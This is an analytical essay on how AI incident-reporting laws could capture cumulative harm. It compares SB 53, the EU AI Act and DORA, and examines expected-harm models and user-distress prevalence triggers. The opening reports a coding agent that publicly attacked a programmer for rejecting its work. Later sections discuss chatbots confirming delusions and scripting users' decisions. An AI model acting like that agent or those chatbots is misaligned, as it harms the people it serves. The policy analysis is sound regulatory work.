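Two of the five cases led to alerts. One involved an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and the other involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work. The other three cases were discarded. They involved an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

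Through the exercise, they found that SB 53 leaves a gap for cumulative harm because it refers to "a single incident" and provides no way to add related incidents together. They concluded that both SB 53 and the AI Act risk missing large-scale manipulation and psychological harm because both laws assess incidents one at a time. They also objected to waiting for confirmed harm, since a developer can often see that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does with them.

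### Severe in total, but not in any one category

The deepfake and psychological-harm cases are the most relevant to cumulative thresholds, but Gomez and colleagues departed from the framework's rules by escalating both on severity. Under the flowchart, a cluster qualifies on severity only if its combined harm reaches Level 4 in at least one category, and neither case reached that level. Both should have moved on to the questions about cross-border spread and irreversible harm, where they might well have qualified anyway.

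The outcome seems sensible even though the rule doesn't produce it. Sexualized deepfakes can violate privacy, cause distress and expose children to abuse at once, and an assessor who looks at each harm separately may underestimate the whole. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that existing severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. The scale also mostly describes how bad a harm is, with little about how many people suffer it, so it's unclear whether ten thousand "substantial" harms together count as "severe". Assessors using the framework therefore know which incidents to combine but have to guess how the combination affects the level.

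In a binding law, this would let a developer argue from the text that no category had reached Level 4, and a court would probably agree. DORA lets thresholds of different kinds count together without converting the number of affected clients into euros. An AI law could similarly treat a cluster as severe if it reached Level 3 in, say, three categories. The drafter would have to ensure that the categories didn't overlap, since otherwise a single deepfake could count as harm to privacy, dignity and civil rights. For continuing harms such as these, the same paper also proposes monitoring how common they are against a tolerated level.

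The test is weak evidence that the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to ten incidents and acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. They chose some incidents to test particular criteria, so the five escalations don't indicate how often real incidents would qualify. The results also depend heavily on interpretation. For example, it's unclear which criterion led them to discard the military targeting systems, because they list the case as a test of excluding military uses but their framework excludes no domain.

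Even the number of incidents is debatable. The influence operations and the planted propaganda appear as two incidents, but both entries include record 968 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Under the framework's grouping criterion, they might be one cluster, which would leave four escalations out of nine.

Their criticism of SB 53 and the AI Act holds up better, because it depends mainly on the wording of the laws. A reader who doesn't accept the severity ratings can still check that SB 53 counts only single incidents.

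### Whether a capability is a root cause

In the bank example, the root cause is a flaw that the bank can fix, but the 60,000 frauds may not involve any flaw. A model that writes persuasive emails for a criminal is doing the same thing it does when it writes them for a charity, and its developer would resist calling this a malfunction.

Most misuse of AI will never be grouped if only technical defects count as root causes. But if a general capability counts as a root cause, nearly all incidents can be grouped. Fluent writing, for example, contributes to fraud, harassment, propaganda and fake reviews, so a court could add all of these together for any popular model. The grouping rule would then exclude almost nothing, and the law would in effect count all harm by model.

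DORA gives little guidance on how specifically root causes must match for incidents to be grouped. The ESAs' *Final Report on RTS and ITS on content, format, timelines and procedures* provides separate fields for high-level, detailed and additional classifications of root causes, but the recurrence rule doesn't specify which must match. The highest level has only five categories, and one of them, system failure or malfunction, covered half of all major incidents in 2025. If a match at that level were enough, a bank would have to group a broken disk with an unrelated software error. But a bank could avoid grouping incidents by describing each one slightly differently if every detail had to match.

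A workable test for AI might treat incidents as sharing a cause if one reasonable change by the developer would have prevented most of them without blocking much legitimate use. Suppose 36,000 of the frauds used a voice-cloning feature that didn't check whether the speaker had consented, and the other 24,000 used ordinary text. A consent check would have stopped most of the voice-cloning frauds, so they share a cause, and their losses total $720 million. The text frauds total $480 million, but no single change would have prevented most of them without also blocking ordinary letters. Grouping all the frauds by model gives $1.2 billion, which exceeds SB 53's amount, but no group formed under this test reaches that amount.

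This test fits DORA's purpose, since a firm that leaves a fixable problem in place after repeated harm is probably managing its risks badly. It would also be fairer to developers than holding them responsible for fluent writing. But it requires officials to judge which changes are reasonable, and a developer could argue that every safeguard would block too much legitimate use. It would also exclude harm with no known remedy, which may be what regulators most need to hear about. A reporting law could cover such harm by also grouping incidents by model, with a higher threshold for the total.

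Whatever test a legislature chose, DORA's word "apparent" would be worth copying. Researchers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, so a developer that had to prove the cause before grouping incidents could wait for years. If an apparent cause were enough, the developer could report the pattern first and correct the explanation later.

### Patterns that no single developer can see

Gomez and colleagues think a single developer can reliably recognize only technical causes when it first assesses an incident. Suppose three companies' chatbots each contribute to 20 suicides or serious injuries within 90 days, always after agreeing with the user that life is hopeless. The shared cause is a behavior that arose separately in each model. The total of 60 exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50, but each company knows of at most 20 because it can't see the others' records.

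DORA has the same gap, because it adds up one firm's incidents over time but not the effects of one failure across firms. If a cloud provider's outage disrupts fifty small banks but stays below the threshold at each, no bank has to report it. Regulators can see much more when the incidents are major, because national authorities pass those reports on to the ESAs and the European Central Bank. The ESAs could therefore see that third parties' failures caused 29 percent of major incidents in 2025, and that a single failure can produce dozens of reports. A technology provider can sometimes file one report on behalf of all the firms affected.

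An AI law could close the gap by requiring developers to send a central body regular counts of harm below the threshold, sorted by apparent cause. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that finding patterns across companies requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to share data. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, is one possible starting point. Even with a shared form, companies would still decide how to classify each incident. If one company classified a suicide under excessive agreement and another classified a similar case under failure to detect a crisis, the central body would miss the connection.

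Simple counts would also include some harms twice. If a criminal writes a script with one company's model and clones a voice with another's, both companies might report the same $20,000 fraud. To find duplicates, the central body would need enough detail to match reports, such as the date, the amount and perhaps the victim's identity. For suicides and psychiatric crises, companies would have to give a government office very sensitive records about people who may never have agreed to share them.

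Some patterns leave no trace that a developer could report. Gomez and colleagues found that the Russian influence operations produced no signal in AI companies' systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered them. Developers would likewise miss frauds in which each conversation looks innocent and only the victims and their banks know about the losses. A central body could notice that thousands of small thefts had a common cause only if banks and police, as well as developers, sent it reports.

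## Expected annual harm as the legal test

DORA's recurrence rule applies to failures that have already happened. A law could instead require a developer to estimate before release how much harm a model will probably add in a year, and base the developer's duties on that estimate. This law wouldn't need a rule for grouping incidents, because the estimate would include every crime or accident to which the model contributes. The difficulty would be putting numbers on events that haven't happened yet.

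### The formula and where it comes from

Expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the average harm from a success. Estimators calculate it separately for each pathway, meaning each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware. They do so once with the model and once without it, then add up the differences:

Added harm = sum over all pathways of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

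N is the number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks the baseline. The 60,000 frauds could arise like this:

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per fraud | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 1.2 million | 5% | $20,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Without it | 500,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $200 million |
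| Added by the model | | | | $1 billion |

If the model only increased the number of attempts, it would add $280 million. If it only made each attempt more convincing, it would add $300 million. Together the two effects add $1 billion, because they multiply. A developer would badly underestimate the harm if it tested how persuasive the model's emails are but not how many more of them criminals will send.

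*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do instead. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. One advantage is that different risks can be measured in a common unit, which helps a regulator avoid accidentally being strict about cyberattacks and lax about weapons. The paper doesn't require thresholds to use expected harm, since a threshold can also be a set of limits, each for a different size of disaster.

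The modelling steps come from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps that must succeed and the damage.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who use little or no AI, mainly from historical data.
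4. Choose measurable indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if a model could complete tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and recalculate the total each time, which gives a range of totals.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts this work among the few publications on which the field's methods are founded. The method is slow, since one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labor market, so a law based on it would handle fraud better than gradual social change.

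### A cyber model with a $500 billion baseline

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the formula into thresholds. It aims to provide a common measure for the danger thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each word differently. It describes its cyber inputs as "author-calibrated priors for illustration" and warns against using them in release decisions without independent validation.

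Their baseline is $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced the estimate by reviewing 27 earlier ones and combining a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for security spending. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime center in 2024, so a law that relied on reported losses would start from a baseline about one-thirtieth as large. The $500 billion includes security spending, which SB 53 probably wouldn't count as property damage, and excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

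Anterola and colleagues divided this total among ten pathways. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They then estimated the effect of a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They assumed it would increase phishing attempts by 20 percent and that 12 percent of the additional attempts would succeed, causing another $19.2 billion of harm. This calculation excludes any benefit the model would give existing criminals. If their success rate also rose to 12 percent, the harm would grow by a further $16 billion.

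The table combines the ten pathways into five groups.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
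| Infrastructure disruption and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Only attacks in the last group cost more than $1 billion each on average. They account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, so on these assumptions a single-incident clause set at $1 billion would leave out nearly all the harm the model adds. This is weak evidence about the real world because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs so that the pathways would sum to $500 billion. They also acknowledge that the large share for low-skill crime is a modelling choice.

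The estimate also excludes any benefit of AI to defenders. If better spam filters and fraud detection offset three quarters of the added harm in the first two groups, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. The original estimate is therefore closer to an upper bound on the harm from these common crimes than to a forecast.

Anterola and colleagues note that the $67.9 billion is an annual total, while SB 53's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident. They use $1 billion only as a rough reference point, and say that an annual total above it does not mean a model has met SB 53's threshold.

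### How the method of release changes the estimate

The same model does more harm when more criminals can use it, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. They set the factor at 1 for a public API (an interface that lets outside customers use the model) and at 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For an API open only to vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals to 0.09 for state-backed attackers, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

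| Method of release | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
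| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Dividing the $1 billion limit by $67.9 billion shows that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under a public API. For a $500 million limit, they would have to cut it to about 0.7 percent. These are targets for an auditor to check, and nobody has shown that any existing vetting system meets them. The factors themselves are guesses with no cited source.

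A legislature could use this approach to avoid having to choose between releasing a model and banning it. The same model could be too dangerous as an open download but acceptable for a few hundred hospitals and banks. However, the estimate for public release exceeds $1 billion so easily that a law with that limit might cover nearly every popular model. In a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Using GPT-5.5's result lowers the estimate only to $55.9 billion. A model that never completed the attack would still have an estimate of $49.9 billion, because the assumptions about phishing and ordinary fraud don't depend on this test.

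### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. For cybercrime, researchers can use breach reports and insurance claims, and they can let a model attack a simulated network. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success. Experts can still estimate the probabilities, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes.

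Existing tests also cover the problem unevenly. Models do very well on written questions about planning, while the physical and hands-on stages lack agreed tests. Every necessary stage must succeed, so if one has a 1 percent chance of success, perfect help with all the others can't raise the overall chance above 1 percent. Anthropic's trials come closest to testing the whole process. They measured a 1.82-fold improvement in scores with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.97-fold improvement with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset mark of two. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

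A law that relied on expected harm alone would therefore work worst for biological weapons, the first danger on SB 53's list. Developers might report a figure for them that no one can test, or leave them out and report only the harms they can count.

### Sixty thousand frauds against one disaster

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected cost is $100 million a year. The frauds cost $1.2 billion, so an expected-harm test treats them as twelve times as harmful, or ten times after subtracting the frauds that would have happened anyway. A single-incident test instead covers the disaster and ignores the frauds.

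The disaster's place in this ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the yearly probability were 1 in 83, the disaster's expected cost would equal that of the frauds. It would take a very long time to learn the probability from experience, because the chance of ten years without a disaster is 99 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 89 percent if it is 1 in 83. Fraud is easier to measure because investigators can count cases afterward, even if they miss many.

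Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events account for much of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately. Even with perfect estimates, a legislature might want to give extreme outcomes more weight than they receive in an expected-harm calculation. A $100 billion loss could bankrupt the developer and its insurers, leaving most victims without compensation. A disaster of that size might also overwhelm the hospitals, courts and banks that help people recover from smaller harms. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds may be especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable.

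Giving extra weight to large events means accepting more total harm to reduce the chance of a disaster, but some regulators accept that trade. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of up to 1 in 100,000, but one that kills 100 people only 1 in 10 million. An accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule in effect weights each accident by the square of its size. Applied to money, it would give the disaster more than 400,000 times the weight of all the frauds together. A much milder weighting would also put the disaster first. Expected harm multiplies probability by the size of the loss. If the loss is first raised to the power of about 1.16, the disaster and the frauds come out equal, and any higher power ranks the disaster above the frauds.

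When harms differ this much in size, any single formula gives almost no weight to one of them. A law could instead set two limits, for example $1 billion of added expected harm a year and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing at least $100 billion. The frauds would reach the yearly limit, and the disaster would exceed the probability limit even though its expected cost is only $100 million. Two limits would also fit existing practice, since Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of probability and severity instead of one average.

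### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind has already written expected harm into a safety policy. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, set a threshold for a model that gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", as Anterola and colleagues quote it. The thresholds for manipulation and for help with biological and similar weapons ended with the same phrase. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaced that text in April 2026. It is still meant to address "severe risks", but its thresholds may be worded differently.

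"Additional" requires a baseline, which for cyberattacks was a world without generative AI. "Expected" allows unlikely disasters and frequent small harms to count toward the same total. But "severe scale" has no figure or time period attached, so it is unclear whether the frauds' cost, $100 million in a month and $1.2 billion in a year, is severe over either period. It is also unclear whether "high impact" applies to each attack or to all of them together. The frauds probably qualify if the attacks are counted together, but not if each must have a high impact by itself, whatever their total.

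The manipulation threshold is better suited to cumulative harm. Google DeepMind (2025) said it covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model". A model that gradually persuaded thousands of people to hand over their savings could fit that description without causing any single dramatic event.

These gaps have legal consequences, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An official who thought $1.2 billion of fraud was severe would have to argue against the company's reading of a term it wrote but didn't define. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the current version for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. A legislature that liked the wording could make it usable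 by adding an amount, a twelve-month period and a baseline date.

### Whether anyone could rely on the estimate

The choice of baseline can decide the result before anyone tests a model. Suppose three companies offer equally useful models, and criminals would switch to another if one disappeared. Each company can claim that its model adds no fraud, although the three together add $1 billion. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers might all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, and the law would still need a rule for dividing the harm among the three companies.

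Developers could also adjust the inputs. Lowering the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage by 20 percent each would cut an honest estimate of $2 billion to about $820 million. None of the four changes would look outrageous alone. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to create this incentive, and suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps. Someone who estimates one step can't easily tell which answer would keep the total below the limit. Regulators may also have to make their own estimates.

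Limited evidence suggests that reviewers notice bad inputs. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three, but this tested only one person in one field. The choice of estimator also matters. When Murray and colleagues used AI models in place of human experts, the models gave substantially higher estimates of how much certain systems would help attackers. A law would have to specify who makes the estimate, or each side would pick the estimators it preferred.

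A dollar figure can also look more exact than it is. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues used a 60 percent success rate from the simulated network, but multiplying their estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent. They call the sevenfold difference an open modelling question. With the lower rate, the estimated added harm from these attacks would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

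The usual way to handle uncertainty in these estimates is to report a range. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range and give no clear line, and recommends thresholds with a margin of safety. A law then has to specify which point in the range to compare with its limit. If the best estimate is $600 million a year and the range is $100 million to $3 billion, the model meets a $1 billion limit on the best estimate but exceeds it on the upper end. Using the upper end gives developers a reason to fund research that narrows the range.

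But a range covers only the uncertainties included in the model. The cyber model varies the $500 billion baseline but keeps the assumed increases in attempts fixed. At the central baseline, the expected annual harm from public release would fall below $1 billion only if those increases were about 68 times smaller, for example 0.3 percent more phishing attempts instead of 20 percent. Increases that small may be implausible for a very capable model, but the range in the table doesn't account for them.

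Judges would struggle to decide whether the right success rate for phishing is 10 or 12 percent. They could more easily check whether a developer used the required method, consulted independent assessors, disclosed its assumptions and answered serious criticism. A duty to prepare and publish an estimate would therefore be easier to enforce than a fine for exceeding $1 billion of expected harm, where the outcome would depend on which side's expert the judge believed.

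### Turning the estimate into a capability test

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates mainly to set simpler capability thresholds. Experts would work out in advance how capable a model can be before its expected harm becomes unacceptable, and the developer would only have to test for that capability. This would keep most of the disputed risk calculations out of individual release decisions, but the experts would still have to update the threshold as criminals and defenses changed.

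Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold of this simpler kind. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing budget. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts fail. A legislature that wanted to guard against flukes would have to require several successes or a minimum success rate.

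They also say that this threshold doesn't depend on their dollar estimates. That makes it more robust, but it no longer tracks the harm they calculated. A model that fails the network attack every time would pass, even though they estimate that it would add $49.9 billion of harm, almost all of it from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. The simpler test would therefore miss much of the same harm that a single-incident clause misses. To cover the 60,000 frauds, a legislature would need a capability test designed for fraud, such as how many simulated victims one criminal could deceive in a day with the model's help.

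## Rates of harm among users as a trigger

Once people are using a model, its developer can look for signs of harm in their conversations instead of forecasting harm. A law could base a prevalence trigger on these measurements, with a threshold set as a rate or share of users, conversations or outputs. For example, a developer might have to notify a regulator when more than 0.1 percent of its weekly users show signs of psychosis. This kind of trigger suits harm that builds up across millions of conversations, because nobody has to identify an incident or decide which incidents to group. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates that a legislature could start from, but neither company measured how much harm its models caused.

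### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
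| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might shift significantly as its definitions, methods and user population changed.

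For suicide, the two percentage columns measure different things. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The three groups of users also overlap, since one person can show signs of both psychosis and suicidal planning. Adding the three rates gives 0.37 percent of users, or about 3 million people, but if the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million.

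Later accounts sometimes merge the figures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the 0.07 percent rate to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation together, although OpenAI's separate rate for suicidal planning was more than twice as high. This error would matter under a trigger of 0.1 percent, because the suicidal planning rate would exceed it and the 0.07 percent rate would not.

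A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. A law that used a yearly threshold would have to require developers to count distinct users over the whole year.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates of distress. If the October rate for psychosis or mania still held, growth in users alone would have raised the number showing signs to 630,000.

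### Anthropic's rates per conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied whether a chatbot could distort its users' beliefs and choices. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

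- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot make or script personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

A small Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so this method would miss the 60,000 frauds.

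Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at the severe level, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

They also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot wrote. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and for distorted actions in 0.018 percent (about 270). These figures are probably lower bounds, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

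OpenAI's 0.07 percent and Anthropic's 0.076 percent are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users with symptoms, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could mislead someone. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week, 0.076 percent of conversations would mean about 0.76 percent of users each week if the risk were spread evenly, but only 0.076 percent if a few users had nothing but such conversations.

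To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The increase came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to those models. A shift toward more personal topics can't explain all of the increase, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed during the year.

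### Why distress among users is not harm from the model

Some people who use chatbots are already ill or suicidal, so OpenAI's rates would be well above zero even if ChatGPT helped every one of them. For the same reason, thousands of a large developer's users would die by suicide each year even if its model contributed to none of the deaths. Improving a model can even raise the rate, because more users will confide in a chatbot if they learn that it responds well in a crisis. A chatbot that responds badly could lower its rate by driving those users away.

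Developers could estimate their own contribution by giving a new model to a random half of their users. Suppose each half has 10 million people, and 15,000 of those with the old model and 18,000 of those with the new one show signs of suicidal planning. The gap of 3,000 is more than 16 times the typical random variation, so the new model almost certainly caused it. However, the new model might have led more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, without making anyone more suicidal. The experiment also can't show whether users would be better off with neither model.

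A legislature could instead base the trigger on something the developer controls more directly, such as how often its model responds badly to a person in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the kind of distress. But it doesn't give the rate of such responses in ordinary use, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many distressed users received one. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

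### Standing conditions and tolerances

Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition, meaning that it continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single event. Rules written for incidents handle it badly. If any harm triggers a report, reports are constant and soon become meaningless, but if a report requires a distinct event, none is ever triggered.

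Drawing on their test of reporting rules against ten AI incidents, they propose three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, so that regulators can compare figures from different companies.
2. Monitor those harms continuously, instead of relying on occasional studies.
3. Set tolerances, and require a report when a rate jumps above its baseline, stays elevated for a set period or crosses a limit for a particular harm.

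Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of using rates of harm as a trigger from finance. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed a tolerance, and British financial firms must define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A bank can add up its fraud losses in money, but a chatbot developer has only indirect signs of harm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that reliable baselines would take sustained data collection, probably across several companies. They also warn that if monitoring begins without agreed categories, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

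Even with an agreed baseline, harm that existed when monitoring began counts as normal. If a model was already worsening psychosis in thousands of people by then, it can continue at the same rate without setting off an alarm. The third step's limits for particular harms are important because they can catch a level of harm that is too high but isn't rising.

### Counts, rates and changes

The table compares three possible triggers based on how many users show signs of psychosis or mania: 600,000 users in a week, 0.1 percent of weekly users, and a rate more than 20 percent above the previous year's.

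| Situation | 600,000 users | 0.1% of users | 20% rise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service grows from 800 to 900 million users, with a steady rate of 0.07% | Yes | No | No |
| With 800 million users, the rate rises from 0.07% to 0.09% in a year | Yes | No | Yes |
| A companion app has 2 million users and a steady rate of 0.5% | No | Yes | No |
| With 800 million users, a rate of 0.07% rises by a tenth each year for five years | Yes | Yes | No |

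An absolute count rises as a service gains users, which makes sense if officials want to know how many people might need help. But like the ARCH Act's fixed total of deaths, it favors small services, and only the fixed rate covers the companion app.

The overall rate of harm among a developer's users can fall just because the mix of uses changes. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. A developer that attracts millions of programmers will therefore report a lower overall rate even if its other users are no better off. Measuring the rate separately for each type of use would prevent this.

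Comparing each year with the last detects sudden jumps but can miss slow deterioration. In the table's last row, the rate grows by 61 percent over five years, but never by as much as 20 percent in a single year. A baseline fixed at a past date would detect this growth, although the baseline would become less relevant over time.

Small companies also need wider tolerances or longer counting windows. With 100,000 users and a weekly rate of 0.07 percent, a company expects about 70 cases a week, and chance alone would push the count more than 20 percent above that in roughly one week out of twenty. For a service with 800 million users, chance would change the weekly count by only about 0.1 percent, so errors in detection matter far more than chance.

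### Detecting a rare condition

OpenAI notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem can mistakenly set off a trigger based on the rate of harm among users. For example, if the true rate is 0.07 percent, an automated classifier that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag about 0.16 percent of users, more than twice the true rate.

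| Per million users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 700 | 630 |
| Without it | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The classifier flags about 0.16 percent of users, more than twice the true rate, so it sets off a 0.1 percent trigger even though the true rate is below 0.1 percent. Only about 39 percent of the flags are correct. To keep the reported rate below the trigger, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 37 in every 100,000 people without the condition.

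A regulator can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the classifier makes mistakes, but measuring that precisely takes a lot of work. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 people who don't have the condition and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 100 of them. Allowing for chance, its real rate of false flags could be between about 0.08 and 0.12 percent. The true rate of the condition could then be between 0.048 and 0.092 percent.

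Reviewing a sample of the flagged users is much more efficient. If reviewers check 1,000 of them, they can estimate the share of correct flags to within about 3 percentage points. If the classifier catches 90 percent of cases, this narrows the estimate of the true rate to between about 0.065 and 0.075 percent. A law could therefore apply its trigger to the corrected rate and require a range with it.

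False flags have a different effect on a trigger based on changes in the reported rate. If the true rate doubles from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, the share of users flagged rises only from 0.163 to 0.226 percent, an increase of 39 percent, so a trigger set at a 50 percent rise would miss the doubling. If the true rate stays at 0.07 percent but an improved classifier makes half as many false flags, the reported rate falls by 31 percent. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. To address this, a drafter could require developers to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months.

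Severity scales add another source of error. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but a trigger for severe cases depends on telling severe cases from moderate ones. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the classifier rated one in twenty of them as severe, those errors would inflate the count of severe cases by half.

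### The incentive not to look

A developer that searches harder for harm will find more of it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually have the best view of early warning signs and the least reason to report them. If a developer publishes a rate, plaintiffs could cite it as evidence that the company knew about a danger. This could happen in cases like the mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT, several of which a California court has combined into one proceeding, according to OpenAI.

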